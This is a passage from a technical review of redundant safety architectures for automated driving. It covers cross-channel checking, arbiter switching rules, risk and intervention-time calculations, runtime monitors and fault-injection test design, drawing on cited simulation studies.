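The type of error also matters when a channel checks others. A program that misses many objects is dangerous when it drives but only unhelpful as a checker, because a world model with no objects in it gives no grounds for rejecting a plan. Ghost objects do more harm in a checker, because they can lead safety fusion to reject good plans from every other channel. Fu and colleagues warn that a channel that performs poorly in many situations can make the whole system worse. If a third channel made OpenPilot's errors, its 17 misses might do little harm to checking under a worst-result rule, but its three ghost objects might do more.

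### When the two levels interfere

A measure that works well inside a single channel can remove information that the level above needs, or trigger an unintended reaction there. Fu and colleagues do not analyze such interference, but simple examples show how it can arise.

#### A filter that hides a warning

Detectors discard low-probability objects so that the car does not brake for every shadow. Suppose the detectors in two channels put the probability of a pedestrian at the curb at 40% and 45%. If both channels discard everything below 50%, neither reports a pedestrian, and every cross-channel test gives a safe result.

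Together, though, the two hints are strong. Suppose that one such spot in ten contains a pedestrian before any sensor data come in, and that the detectors err independently. The combined odds in favor of a pedestrian are then

(40/60) × (45/55) × 9 ≈ 4.9 to 1,

or about 83%. The factor 9 keeps the calculation from counting the initial one-in-ten chance twice.

The channels can keep their filters if they publish the discarded detections in a separate list, with their probabilities. Only the cross-channel analysis uses this list, so each planner works as before, but there are more false warnings. The 83% figure is also too high if the same fog or odd shadow misled both detectors.

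Protection against faults can hide information in the same way. A range limit that clips a corrupted value inside a neural network may keep the channel driving safely for the moment, but if it doesn't signal the clipping, the fault monitors have nothing to report. The channel should still clip the value, but also publish that it did so.

A channel should also publish its trajectory only after applying its last internal safety rule. If it publishes the trajectory before applying its own distance rule, the cross-channel analysis tests a trajectory that the car will not follow, and may reject the channel for a danger that the rule has already removed.

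When both levels filter their results, the delays also add up. *Argus*, a monitor for driving programs, keeps its latest hazard results in a buffer and takes over only when enough of them are positive. If a channel waits for three detections in a row before it accepts an object, and a monitor above it waits for three hazard results, the monitor cannot begin counting until the channel has accepted the object. At ten updates a second, the monitor reacts 0.4 seconds after the first detection, instead of 0.2 seconds without the channel's filter. A car at 15 m/s travels 3 meters in the extra 0.2 seconds.

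#### One fault, two alarms

A late camera image can set off a timeout alarm inside the channel. It also leaves the channel's world model slightly out of date, so a comparison with the other channels shows a discrepancy. Safety fusion then receives two warnings with a single cause.

Suppose a channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerously wrong, and each kind of warning is 30 times as likely when the channel is wrong as when it is right. One warning raises the chance to about 3%, and two independent warnings raise it to about 47%. If safety fusion treats the timeout and the discrepancy as independent, it may reject a channel that is probably still fit to drive. If several channels share the camera, their scores fall together, and the arbiter may be left with the weakest channel in the car.

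One remedy is to label each alarm with its source and time, so that safety fusion counts alarms from the same source only once. This needs care, because two real faults in one camera would also carry the same label. A channel whose computer has failed should be excluded altogether rather than lose points, because a high comfort score might otherwise offset the loss.

A fault alarm also affects how far a channel can be trusted both to plan and to check other channels' plans. If a fault puts a ghost object into channel A's world model, A may reject the plans of channels B and C as well. Lowering A's own score does not help B and C. Safety fusion has to give less weight to A's column in the table as well as its row, which it can do only if it receives the nine separate results rather than one total per channel.

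Hanselaar and colleagues expect the cross-channel tests to detect a bit flip that produces a dangerous trajectory, even if every monitor inside the affected channel has missed it. They exclude failed brakes and steering actuators, which all the channels share, and regard the tests as adding to ordinary fault protection, not replacing it.

#### A switch in the middle of braking

Giving A's world model less weight can also be dangerous. Channel A is driving at 15 m/s and begins to brake at 4 m/s² for a pedestrian 30 meters ahead. If it kept braking, it would stop after 28 meters. One second into the braking, A's camera raises a fault alarm. Safety fusion disregards A's trajectory and world model, and the arbiter switches to channel B, which has not yet detected the pedestrian.

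By now the car has covered 13 meters and slowed to 11 m/s. Channel B releases the brakes. Half a second later it detects the pedestrian, who is 11.5 meters away, and brakes at 4 m/s² again. From 11 m/s the car needs 15.1 meters to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 5.4 m/s, or 19 km/h. Every component has worked as intended. Channel B could still prevent the collision by braking at 5.3 m/s², but only if its planner permits braking that hard.

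The arbiter could treat the braking as a minimum. The new channel may then brake harder than the old one, but not more gently until its own sensors have confirmed that the spot is empty. This requires a channel to report that it is carrying out a safety response and which object it is responding to. If the object was a ghost, the car keeps braking a little longer than it should, which is unpleasant and may surprise the driver behind.

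### Networks that publish no world model

An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a trajectory or driving commands. If it publishes nothing else, Daruma can still test its trajectory against the other channels' world models, but has no world model from the network to test their trajectories against. With one such network among three channels, six of the nine tests remain. With two, three tests remain, all against a single world model. With three, no tests remain, and the arbiter must go back to comparing trajectories, which can differ for harmless reasons.

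Many networks compute something like a world model as an intermediate step. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, point out that most modern networks produce object detections and a top-down map of the scene, because developers need them for training and debugging. Where these outputs are missing, developers can add them without changing how the network drives.

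Their own safety guard uses such outputs from a driving network called TFv6, together with radar data. It applies five rules, which cover collisions, speed, red lights, pedestrians and steering. When a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one. In simulated scenes with unfamiliar objects, the guard cut collisions with pedestrians from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and the share of successful routes rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%. In familiar scenes, the guard made the results slightly worse.

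The information that a network publishes can be good enough to improve its driving, but it is not independent of the network, so the radar might be the only sensor to reveal a pedestrian whom the network has missed. In a Daruma car, the guard would change the throttle, brake and steering commands after the network has planned its trajectory, so the cross-channel analysis would need the trajectory that results from the corrected commands.

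#### Written reasoning as a substitute

Some newer networks produce a written explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", along with the trajectory. NVIDIA uses the explanations from its Alpamayo 2 Super model in safety validation to help engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action.

The model's explanations are a poor replacement for a world model while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 explanations from the earlier Alpamayo 1.5, each with its trajectory. Fifty of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something that the camera images did not support. In one, the car was supposed to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations of lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases. Of the 100 reliable explanations,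 26 did not match the trajectory, so the explanation was both reliable and consistent with the trajectory in 74 of the 150 cases. The sample favored variety, so these shares do not show how often such errors occur on the road.

A mismatch is still a useful warning. When the explanation was reliable, 27% of the trajectories that did not match it were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. Safety fusion could use mismatches as an additional input. But a sentence about a red light contains no positions or speeds, so the cross-channel analysis cannot use it to test whether another channel's trajectory would hit anything.

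#### A world model from outside the network

The more robust solution is to build a separate world model. *Argus* builds a top-down view from the car's camera images and predicts how all vehicles will move over the next 3 seconds. It enlarges their outlines the further ahead it predicts, to allow for growing errors. If the network's trajectory looks dangerous, a rule-based planner takes over until a series of the network's new trajectories has tested safe. In simulation with three end-to-end driving programs, this prevented 64% of the violations. However, in one of the two sets of tests, the simulator supplied ground-truth data about the surroundings, which a car on the road would not have.

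Waymo also uses a separate check. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories from its generative model. Waymo (2026) calls this layer independent and AI-based, and justifies it by the risk of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, and its vice president of onboard software makes the same criticism of competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But a research survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), also finds that the public evidence for such systems consists mainly of benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and predicts that practical systems will need runtime monitors or safety limits.

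### Synergistic Redundancy

Daruma passes information from the channels to the arbiter. Synergistic Redundancy also sends information from the arbiter back to the channels. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a lidar check that uses no neural network, an earlier form of the check in *Synergistic Simplex*. Synergistic Redundancy builds a two-layer system around this check. The mission layer is a complete driving program, here Apollo 5.0. The safety layer contains only software simple enough to analyze fully.

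The mission layer keeps all its internal measures and has to meet one requirement, which is to publish its perception results. The safety layer compares them with its own list of obstacles. What happens next depends on what it finds:

- If Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before it can stop, the safety layer overrides Apollo and applies the emergency brake.
- If Apollo has missed an obstacle that poses no such risk, the safety layer only reports the miss to Apollo, which can then examine that part of the scene more closely.
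- If smoke or fog makes the lidar check invalid but no dangerous miss has come to light, the safety layer first limits the speed. If that is not enough, it asks Apollo to bring the car to a safe stop.

The safety layer can also send Apollo the locations of obstacles before Apollo detects them, so that the neural network processes those regions first. The layer is fast enough to do this, since its obstacle detection averaged 7 milliseconds in the tests, compared with 69 for Apollo's.

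This feedback would be riskier in Daruma. In Synergistic Redundancy, the safety layer's detections never depend on Apollo, so they remain a valid check even if Apollo copies them. In Daruma, every channel checks every other, so if channels A and B used each other's reports to correct their world models, they would agree more often, including when both were wrong, and the tests between them would be much less useful. A Daruma car could store the discrepancies for its developers without feeding them back to the running channels.

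The main strength of Synergistic Redundancy is a limit that engineers can calculate. With the simulated lidar, the earlier condition for obstacles that the check is certain to find becomes

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034.

The back of a sedan, at 0.75 meters, is therefore certain to appear within 21.2 meters. With that distance, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds and keeps a margin of 0.1 meters has a maximum safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. In dense fog, the same calculation gives about a tenth of that speed.

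Bansal and colleagues tested this with a stationary vehicle in the car's path, at eight starting speeds and ten distances, with ten runs of each combination. They injected faults that made the system treat the vehicle as one Apollo had missed. Below 17.71 m/s, the results matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, the best possible outcome. Daruma has no comparable figure, since nobody can calculate in advance what three neural networks will miss. After a dangerous miss, however, Synergistic Redundancy can only brake, because it has no second channel to continue the journey.

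The safety layer also does not check how Apollo responds to an obstacle it has correctly detected. Bansal and colleagues discuss a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes until Apollo detects the deer, then withdraws its override, even if the car then hits the deer. They chose this behavior because the safety layer cannot plan a path, and hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle. Daruma would keep testing Apollo's trajectory and score it poorly if it led into the deer, and another channel might have found a way past. If none had, the arbiter would have to choose between hitting the deer and an emergency maneuver, and the pattern does not specify how.

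## Deciding when to switch channels

If the arbiter switches channels too late, the new channel can only brake hard. If it switches at the first sign of danger, it abandons a good channel whenever a ghost object appears, and the passengers feel each change. Fu and colleagues list Daruma's inputs for this decision but leave the calculation to the manufacturer. The Safety Shell includes a complete algorithm, in which Hanselaar and colleagues express both danger and preference in seconds so that the arbiter can compare them directly.

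Every channel in the Safety Shell can continue the journey by itself. The arbiter has a simple emergency planner in case no channel offers an acceptable trajectory.

### Risk as probability times severity

Ten times a second, the arbiter steps through each channel's planned trajectory in intervals of 0.1 seconds. For trajectory j, world model i and future moment τ, it computes the risk

R_ij(τ) = Σ P_E,ij(τ) × S_E,ij(τ).

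The sum runs over adverse events E, such as a collision or leaving the lane. P is the probability of the event at that moment, and S is its severity.

The probability comes from three common safety indicators: the time to collision with a slower object ahead, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, and the distance to objects alongside. S-shaped curves centered on 2.5 seconds, 0.3 seconds and 0.5 meters, respectively, convert these indicators into probabilities. As printed, the formula makes the probability rise with the time to collision, which must be a sign error. The probability that the object exists is a further factor, so a doubtful detection can count for less.

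Severity depends on the closing speed and is based on injury statistics. Hanselaar and colleagues added 1 to every value, so the scale for vehicles and pedestrians runs from 1 to 2 and even a slow collision counts.

A risk of 0.25 or more is unreasonable. For example, a 10% chance of a collision with severity 1.8 gives an acceptable risk of 0.18, but a 20% chance of the same collision gives an unreasonable risk of 0.36. A trajectory fails if its risk is unreasonable in any one world model.

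The numbers are useful for ranking trajectories but do not predict accident rates. Hanselaar and colleagues tuned the curves by hand, and the threshold of 0.25 roughly matches what the experimenter felt was unreasonable.

### The last safe intervention time

A trajectory that leads to danger in three seconds may need no response yet, because the channel may still correct it. The arbiter therefore calculates how long the car can follow the trajectory before it has to brake:

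1. It finds the first moment at which the risk reaches the threshold in any world model.
2. For each earlier moment, it constructs a combined trajectory that follows the channel's plan up to that moment and then brakes as hard as the car can.
3. It calculates the risk of each combined trajectory in all the world models.
4. The latest moment from which braking still keeps the risk below the threshold is the last safe intervention time.

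If the original trajectory never reaches the threshold, this time is infinite. If even immediate braking would be too late, it is zero.

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle 57 meters ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop, so it can continue for another 32 meters, or 1.6 seconds. (The real calculation gives a little less, because the risk reaches the threshold before the car touches the obstacle.)

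In the simulations, a trajectory was classed as sufficiently safe if its last safe intervention time was at least 1.9 seconds, and as immediately dangerous if it was 0.4 seconds or less. The 0.4-second threshold allows for the delay before the brakes act.

This takes much more computation than counting votes. With three channels and 3-second predictions, the arbiter may have to test 3 × 30 combined trajectories against three world models at 30 moments each, which makes 8,100 risk values every tenth of a second. A modern processor can manage that, but the low failure rate that Drago and colleagues assumed for simple voters would be harder to justify for this arbiter.

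### Preference measured in seconds

Each channel has a consideration time, which determines how early the arbiter may use it to replace a channel that is heading for danger. A preferred channel has a longer consideration time, so it becomes eligible earlier.

Hanselaar and colleagues derive a starting value from braking distances. A car at speed v needs v² / (2a_L) meters to stop with its maximum braking a_L. A channel that wants to brake more gently, at a_i, needs v² / (2a_i) meters. The difference between the two distances, divided by the speed, is how much earlier the gentle braking has to begin:

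t_C = (1/v) × (v² / (2a_i) − v² / (2a_L)).

A car traveling at 20 m/s needs 57.1 meters to stop at the desired deceleration of 3.5 m/s², and 25 meters at the available 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, it covers the difference of 32.1 meters in about 1.6 seconds. For a channel that may brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of 3.5 m/s², the corresponding time is only about 1.0 second.

The formula simplifies to (v/2) × (1/a_i − 1/a_L), so the right consideration time is proportional to speed. With a fixed value of 1.6 seconds, the channel could brake at about 2.2 m/s² from 10 m/s but would need about 4.3 m/s² from 30 m/s. Hanselaar and colleagues offer the formula only as a first estimate and acknowledge that they have no formal rule for tuning it. Engineers might, for instance, shorten the consideration time of a channel that often raises false alarms.

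The preference can also change during a drive. The current consideration time is

t_C / (1 + ρg),

where g counts how often the channel's trajectories have recently fallen short of the 1.9 seconds, and ρ sets how much each occurrence matters. If ρ is 0.1, three such occurrences reduce a consideration time of 1.8 seconds to about 1.4. A rival with 1.5 seconds then becomes the preferred channel.

This adjustment could favor the wrong channel. Suppose channel B keeps reporting a ghost object that channels A and C do not. B plans a trajectory around it that passes every test. A's and C's trajectories lead through the ghost object and fail in B's world model, so their consideration times shrink and B moves up. The simulations could not reveal this effect because Hanselaar and colleagues switched the adjustment off for these short scenarios.

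### Three rules in order

At every step, the arbiter goes through three rules and stops at the first one that selects a channel. The simulations used consideration times of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds for channels 1, 2 and 3.

1. **Prefer the better channel.** If at least 2 seconds have passed since the last switch, and a more preferred channel has a sufficiently safe trajectory, the arbiter selects it.
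2. **Leave a dangerous channel.** Otherwise, the arbiter looks for sufficiently safe channels whose consideration time is at least as long as the current channel's last safe intervention time. If there are any, it selects the most preferred.
3. **Brake in an emergency.** Otherwise, the arbiter keeps the current channel as long as its last safe intervention time is above 0.4 seconds. At 0.4 seconds or less, it starts the emergency maneuver.

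The 2-second wait applies only to the first rule, so it never delays a switch for safety. *ROSE-Drive* (November 2026), a driving system, similarly limits switching one level lower, between two controllers that steer the car along a path. It switches from the conventional controller to the learned one only after a persistent tracking error, and switches back only after the error has stayed low.

The emergency maneuver in the simulations was full braking along the path of whichever channel had the longest last safe intervention time. The car can therefore swerve while braking if a channel has planned a way around the obstacle. Once a channel offers a sufficiently safe trajectory again, the arbiter can return control to it.

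The first rule would also prevent the collision in the previous section's example, where the car released its brakes because control passed to a channel that had not yet detected the pedestrian. In the Safety Shell, the new channel's trajectory would fail when checked against the old channel's world model. But the rule would not give this protection if the arbiter disregarded that world model because of a fault alarm.

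The fixed thresholds can keep the car on its current channel even when the alternative is clearly safer. Suppose the current channel has 0.6 seconds left and the only alternative has 1.8. The second rule excludes the alternative because it has less than 1.9 seconds. The car stays with the current channel until 0.4 seconds remain and then brakes as hard as it can.

When every trajectory is dangerous, the arbiter starts the emergency maneuver without checking whether one of the channels would expose people to less risk. Hanselaar and colleagues leave this problem to future work, which they think should include an ethical framework.

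### A pedestrian in the wrong place

In one simulation, a pedestrian is about to cross the road in front of a car with two channels. Channel 1, which is in control, estimates that the pedestrian is well away from the road, so it plans to drive on. Channel 2 estimates that the pedestrian is close to the road and predicts that they will cross.

The arbiter tests channel 1's trajectory against channel 2's world model and finds that the risk will reach the threshold in 1.8 seconds. The last safe intervention time is 1.6 seconds. Channel 2 has a sufficiently safe trajectory, but its consideration time is only 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter keeps channel 1. Waiting lets channel 1 correct its plan or channel 2 withdraw a false alarm.

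A tenth of a second later, channel 1 still has the pedestrian in the wrong place. The last safe intervention time has dropped to 1.5 seconds, which equals channel 2's consideration time. The arbiter switches to channel 2, which continues the journey without an emergency stop.

If channel 2 had no safe trajectory either, the arbiter would keep channel 1 for about another 1.1 seconds and then brake.

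### The 2023 simulations

Hanselaar and colleagues also tested the Safety Shell in the simulations from the section on redundant architectures. They ran ten scripted tests, most at 18 target speeds. They limited channel 3 to 50 km/h to reflect the cost of a third complete channel.

The table below gives the share of journeys that each design completed when only one channel had an insufficiency. In the first four rows, channel 1 had the insufficiency, and none of the designs in the table collided. A single channel without checks collided in 78% of runs with a wrong prediction and in all runs with the other three errors. In the last two rows, channel 2 reported the ghost pedestrian.

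| Insufficiency | Separate safety world model | Fused free space | Three world models | Safety Shell, two channels | Safety Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction for a merging vehicle | 0% | not tested | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Missed object | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Object in the wrong place | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous trajectory | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
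| Ghost pedestrian in the lane | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ghost pedestrian at a left turn | 0% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The benefit of a second full planner was clearest in the tests with dangerous trajectories. The world model was correct in these tests, but the planner did not respond properly to a merging vehicle or a pedestrian in the lane, so the car with fused free space could only stop.

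With a ghost pedestrian in the lane, the Safety Shell braked at only 0.2 m/s² on average. At the left turn it braked at 3.6 m/s², but a single channel without the ghost object braked about as hard just to make the turn.

The merging vehicle was harder to handle. At speeds of 10 m/s and above, even the Safety Shell needed emergency braking before it could continue.

A third channel mattered most when channels 1 and 2 had the same insufficiency.

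| Insufficiency in channels 1 and 2 | Two channels: collisions | Two channels: journeys completed | Three channels: collisions | Three channels: journeys completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 72% | 28% | 0% | 94% |
| Missed object | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Object in the wrong place | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Dangerous trajectory | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The collision figures for missed objects follow almost directly from the test design, which always left the third world model intact. The completion rates are more informative, because the car with three world models but only one planner completed just half of the journeys with a missed object.

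Even a slow third channel was useful. Only one of the 18 runs failed (94% success), at 90 km/h, because a channel limited to 50 km/h could not reach the goal in time. When only channel 1 had an insufficiency, the arbiter chose channel 2, so the three-channel car was as fast as the two-channel car.

#### Late detections

In a further set of runs at 8, 17 and 25 m/s, channel 2 detected the missed object only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before the expected impact. A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs v / (2a) seconds of warning to stop for a stationary obstacle. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², this is 0.5 seconds for a car travelling at 8 m/s, 1.1 seconds at 17 m/s and 1.6 seconds at 25 m/s. At 25 m/s, braking alone would therefore be too late in every run.

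At every warning time, the two-channel Safety Shell had fewer collisions than the design with a separate safety world model, because it could brake along a path that avoided the object. It was roughly as safe as the fused free space design. The three-channel version again had no collisions, because its third channel had detected the object from the start.

### What the simulations assumed

The ten tests cover typical severe crashes but are a tiny sample of real traffic. Hanselaar and colleagues write that generalizing from these tests to all driving would be a fallacy.

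The world models were also unrealistically accurate. Apart from the one scripted error, each predicted the movements of all observed objects correctly for up to 3 seconds. Real channels disagree more, so the risk in at least one world model would reach the threshold more often. The arbiter would switch or brake more often than it did in the simulations, and the scripted tests cannot show how much this would reduce availability.

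Engineers also have to choose the risk threshold, the two safety limits, the consideration times and the waiting time. Raising the risk threshold reduces false alarms but delays the response to real dangers. Hanselaar and colleagues say their own settings could be optimized further.

The largest gap is in choosing the channels. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no way to measure how different two channels are or how many of their unknown insufficiencies overlap, so a manufacturer cannot tell in advance whether a given pair will behave like the cars in the first table or the two-channel cars in the second.

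### Two neural driving programs in a realistic simulator

*Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024) tests the architecture in a more realistic simulator, because the earlier scenarios were few and played out the same way every time. The paper reports a significant gain in safety and availability over the individual channels. This comparison is weaker than the 2023 one because a channel driving alone has no other channel to check it.

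*Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification* (Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas, 2025) reused the test setup to find out why channels get into danger. Two neural driving programs, LAV and Transfuser, served as the channels on six routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The software identified hazardous scenarios and their probable causes by comparing how many objects each program detected and where each placed the car, and by using the safety scores from the cross-channel analysis.

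The software found 87% of the scenarios that the simulation's operator considered hazardous, but the operator judged 48% of the hazards it reported to be unrealistic. If both figures refer to the same runs, for every 100 real hazards the software would find 87, miss 13 and raise about 80 false alarms.

The software identified 125 contributing issues. It attributed 67 to motion planning, 49 to the world model and 6 to the car's estimate of its own position, and left 3 unexplained. These counts include issues from the false alarms, so they do not show how often each cause leads to real danger.

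The false alarms came from LAV, whose world model was too conservative, while Transfuser did not detect pedestrians at all. An arbiter that gave LAV's world model less weight would reduce unnecessary braking, but it would also weaken the car's only protection for pedestrians.

In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, a master's thesis on the same pair of programs, Selva Kumar (2024) reports a scene in which both programs missed a bicycle, so comparing them could not have revealed the error. Selva Kumar also found false alarms and missed hazards when the software looked for specific situations, such as the car following another vehicle too closely. Selva Kumar concludes that engineers have to adapt the alarm thresholds to the driving programs in use, so settings that work for one pair of channels may not suit another.

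### Switching to a remote operator

An arbiter can continue the journey only if the vehicle has a second complete channel. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) use a person in a control center instead. They developed their method, graceful degradation, for a driverless parcel van. The vehicle gives up its functions step by step instead of all at once.

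An onboard monitor checks two things:

- **The area ahead.** From the van's speed and steering, the monitor calculates a zone that must be free of obstacles. If the number of lidar points inside the zone exceeds a limit, it assumes that there is an obstacle.
- **The camera.** If the image is not sharp enough, leaves may be covering the lens or it may be too dark.

If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and alerts the operator, who looks at the live sensor data and decides what to do. If children are playing in the road, the operator waits for them to leave and then restores full autonomy. If a garbage can narrows the lane, the operator can select a limited mode, in which the van needs less free space around it and tries again while the operator watches. If leaves cover the camera, somebody has to remove them. The operator can also drive the van remotely.

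The van can reduce its own autonomy, but only the operator can restore it. This rule prevents the software from repeatedly stopping and starting in front of the same obstacle. However, whenever a garbage can is in the way, the van has to wait until a person responds. Aniculaesei and colleagues want a later version to switch to the limited mode without stopping first.

The mode logic is simple enough to verify with a model checker, a program that examines every possible state. The proof covers only mode switching, not obstacle detection, and it assumes negligible delays in the sensors and the radio link. If the link fails, as apparently happened to the robotaxis in Wuhan, the van can still stop by itself, but nobody can remotely restore its autonomy.

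Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the method on a one-eighth-scale model car and then on a full-size electric vehicle at a test track in Brunswick, Germany. Sunlight and the larger number of lidars produced false points, which they had to filter out. They then drove the vehicle toward a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s. According to the paper, the system requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". A request at that distance would be too late, because even at 5 m/s a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 1.6 meters to stop. The researchers may mean that the vehicle came to rest 1 meter from the object.

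The monitor also detected a translucent bag placed over the camera. These trials show that the method can work on a real vehicle. But the evaluation was purely qualitative, so there is no rate of missed obstacles or unnecessary stops to compare with the Safety Shell's results.

### Commands that are safe but wrong

A car can drive without any danger of a collision and still fail to do its job, for instance when a faulty route command makes it skip a stop or enter a closed area. The Safety Shell would probably not detect such a command, because its risk calculation covers only the next few seconds and does not include the purpose of the journey.

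In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri check each high-level command before the car carries it out. Their monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if any predicted state violates a driving or mission condition. The driving conditions cover the distance to other vehicles, the time to collision and the distance to the edge of the road. The mission conditions require the car to be able to reach all its checkpoints and its goal without entering a restricted zone or exhausting its remaining budget. After a rejection, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

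The two researchers injected faulty commands into a simple highway simulation, with 108 runs for each type of monitor.

| Monitor | Successful missions | Rate of detecting infeasible missions | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Current state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicted driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Predicted driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

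Checking only the current state of the mission detected many problems but did not save any additional missions, because by then it was often too late to recover. The full monitor was also often too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead, activating the fallback 15 to 17 times per run and succeeding in little more than half of the runs. Looking four steps ahead raised success to 72%, and looking further added almost nothing.

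Tsai and Hariri consider four steps the best compromise, but their data on unnecessary interventions do not clearly support this choice. In runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands with four steps, 11% with six and 2% with eight. These averages seem to come from only a handful of runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

The result does not seem to depend on the planner. In a smaller trial with 36 runs per version, a neural network supplied the commands. It completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a monitor that checked only driving safety, and 75% with the full monitor.

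Most of the remaining failures occurred even though the monitor had intervened. The fallback was active in all 30 failed runs, and in 24 of them the car also violated the driving conditions. Only 9 involved late or missed detection of the mission problem, while 21 took place in dense traffic, where slowing down in the lane was often not enough to recover. Without a second planner, the monitor could reject a bad route but not find a better one.

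## Testing the combined system

Most of the tests described so far examine one level of protection at a time. Range limits and DiverseAV work inside one channel, while the Safety Shell simulations started from scripted errors that any protection inside the channel had already missed. A manufacturer that combines the two levels needs to know whether they complement, duplicate or interfere with each other. Testers can find out by switching each level on and off separately.

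### Four runs for every error

For each injected fault or perception error, testers run the same scenario four times: with neither intra-channel mitigation nor cross-channel analysis, with each alone, and with both. The traffic, random numbers and moment of injection stay the same in all four runs.

Testers switch off the cross-channel analysis by locking the arbiter to channel 1, but leave the other channels running so that the computing load does not change. They switch off intra-channel mitigation by disabling the measure under test, such as a range limit or a distance rule, in every channel. Sensor fusion is harder to remove because a detector trained on camera and lidar data may behave oddly when given only one of them, so a version trained for a single sensor is a fairer comparison.

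Testers have to inject the error before both levels of mitigation. Deleting a pedestrian from a finished world model bypasses sensor fusion, so fusion would appear useless however good it was. To test fusion, testers should delete the pedestrian from the camera detector's output and leave the lidar data unchanged.

The table below uses invented numbers to show four possible results, as collisions per 1,000 runs.

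| Result | Neither level | Intra-channel only | Cross-channel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The levels complement each other | 400 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Intra-channel mitigation adds nothing to cross-channel analysis | 400 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Cross-channel analysis adds nothing | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Intra-channel mitigation does harm once cross-channel analysis is active | 400 | 100 | 80 | 130 |

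The combined system should be compared with the better of the two levels alone. In the last row, the combined system prevents two thirds of the collisions that occur without any protection, but the car would be safer with the intra-channel measure switched off.

A level that prevents no additional collisions can still be worth keeping. For example, if a range limit corrects errors before they reach the world model, the arbiter has to switch channels less often. Testers therefore need to make the same comparison for every metric, not just collisions.

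Because the runs come in matched sets, small differences can be meaningful. Suppose 12 scenarios end in a collision only when both levels are active, and 2 only when the cross-channel analysis runs alone. If the intra-channel measure made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

The number of runs grows quickly. Testing 20 errors in 30 scenarios, with four configurations and ten repetitions, takes 24,000 runs. At nine minutes per run, one simulator would need 150 days. A targeted search for dangerous errors can shorten this, but it should not be limited to errors that are dangerous in an unprotected car. A ghost object at the roadside may be harmless until a safety check reacts to it, so the plan also needs some randomly chosen errors and some runs with no errors injected.

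### Which errors to inject

| Injected error | What it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One error in one channel | the ordinary case for both levels | both levels together do no better than one |
| The same error in two channels | whether anything outside the pair can reveal it | a collision without any prior alarm |
| A ghost object in one channel | whether one wrong channel can block the others | a hard stop on a free road |
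| A failure of the arbiter | the arbiter's own backup | no channel controls the car, or the wrong one does |
| A failure of a shared sensor, clock or power supply | the independence of the channels | several channels degrade together |

Testers should inject the ghost object once into the channel that is driving and once into a channel that is only checking. In the second case, the ghost object may lead the arbiter to reject every other channel's plan.

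Tests that inject errors into both channels also need two versions, one with identical errors and one with different errors. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out that the value of diversity depends on whether simultaneous failures are identical. If both channels miss a cyclist, neither world model can reveal the danger in the other channel's plan, but if one channel misses the cyclist and the other places them a meter too far to the left, the second world model may still reveal the danger in the first channel's plan.

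Fu and colleagues expect that all channels will sometimes have an insufficiency at the same time. They suggest switching to a channel whose insufficiency is not safety-critical, or performing an evasive maneuver. A test that injects a different error into each channel, with only one of the errors harmless, would show whether the arbiter can find the harmless one.

The arbiter can fail silently or erratically, so testers might freeze it in one run and make it select the lowest-scoring channel in another. While it is frozen, the car cannot switch channels, and the measures inside the current channel may be the only protection left. A measure that adds nothing in the other tests may therefore help in this one.

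Combinations of faults in shared parts deserve attention. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which presents a catalog of sensor faults and a toolkit for injecting them, has a category for faults that interact. For example, a cracked lens lets in moisture, and the crack and condensation together scatter light in complex ways. Frames that are out of sync can combine with delayed radar echoes, or with blended camera frames, to duplicate objects. If one timing fault caused this in both the camera and the radar, the same ghost object might appear in both and seem real.

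The test plan should also include planning errors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a mathematical model of intersections and finds that the failure rate of the driving policy, including its safety monitors, affects safety most. This result depends partly on the chosen failure rates. Even so, a campaign that only deletes and adds objects in the world model would not test how the planner responds when that model is correct.

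### What to measure

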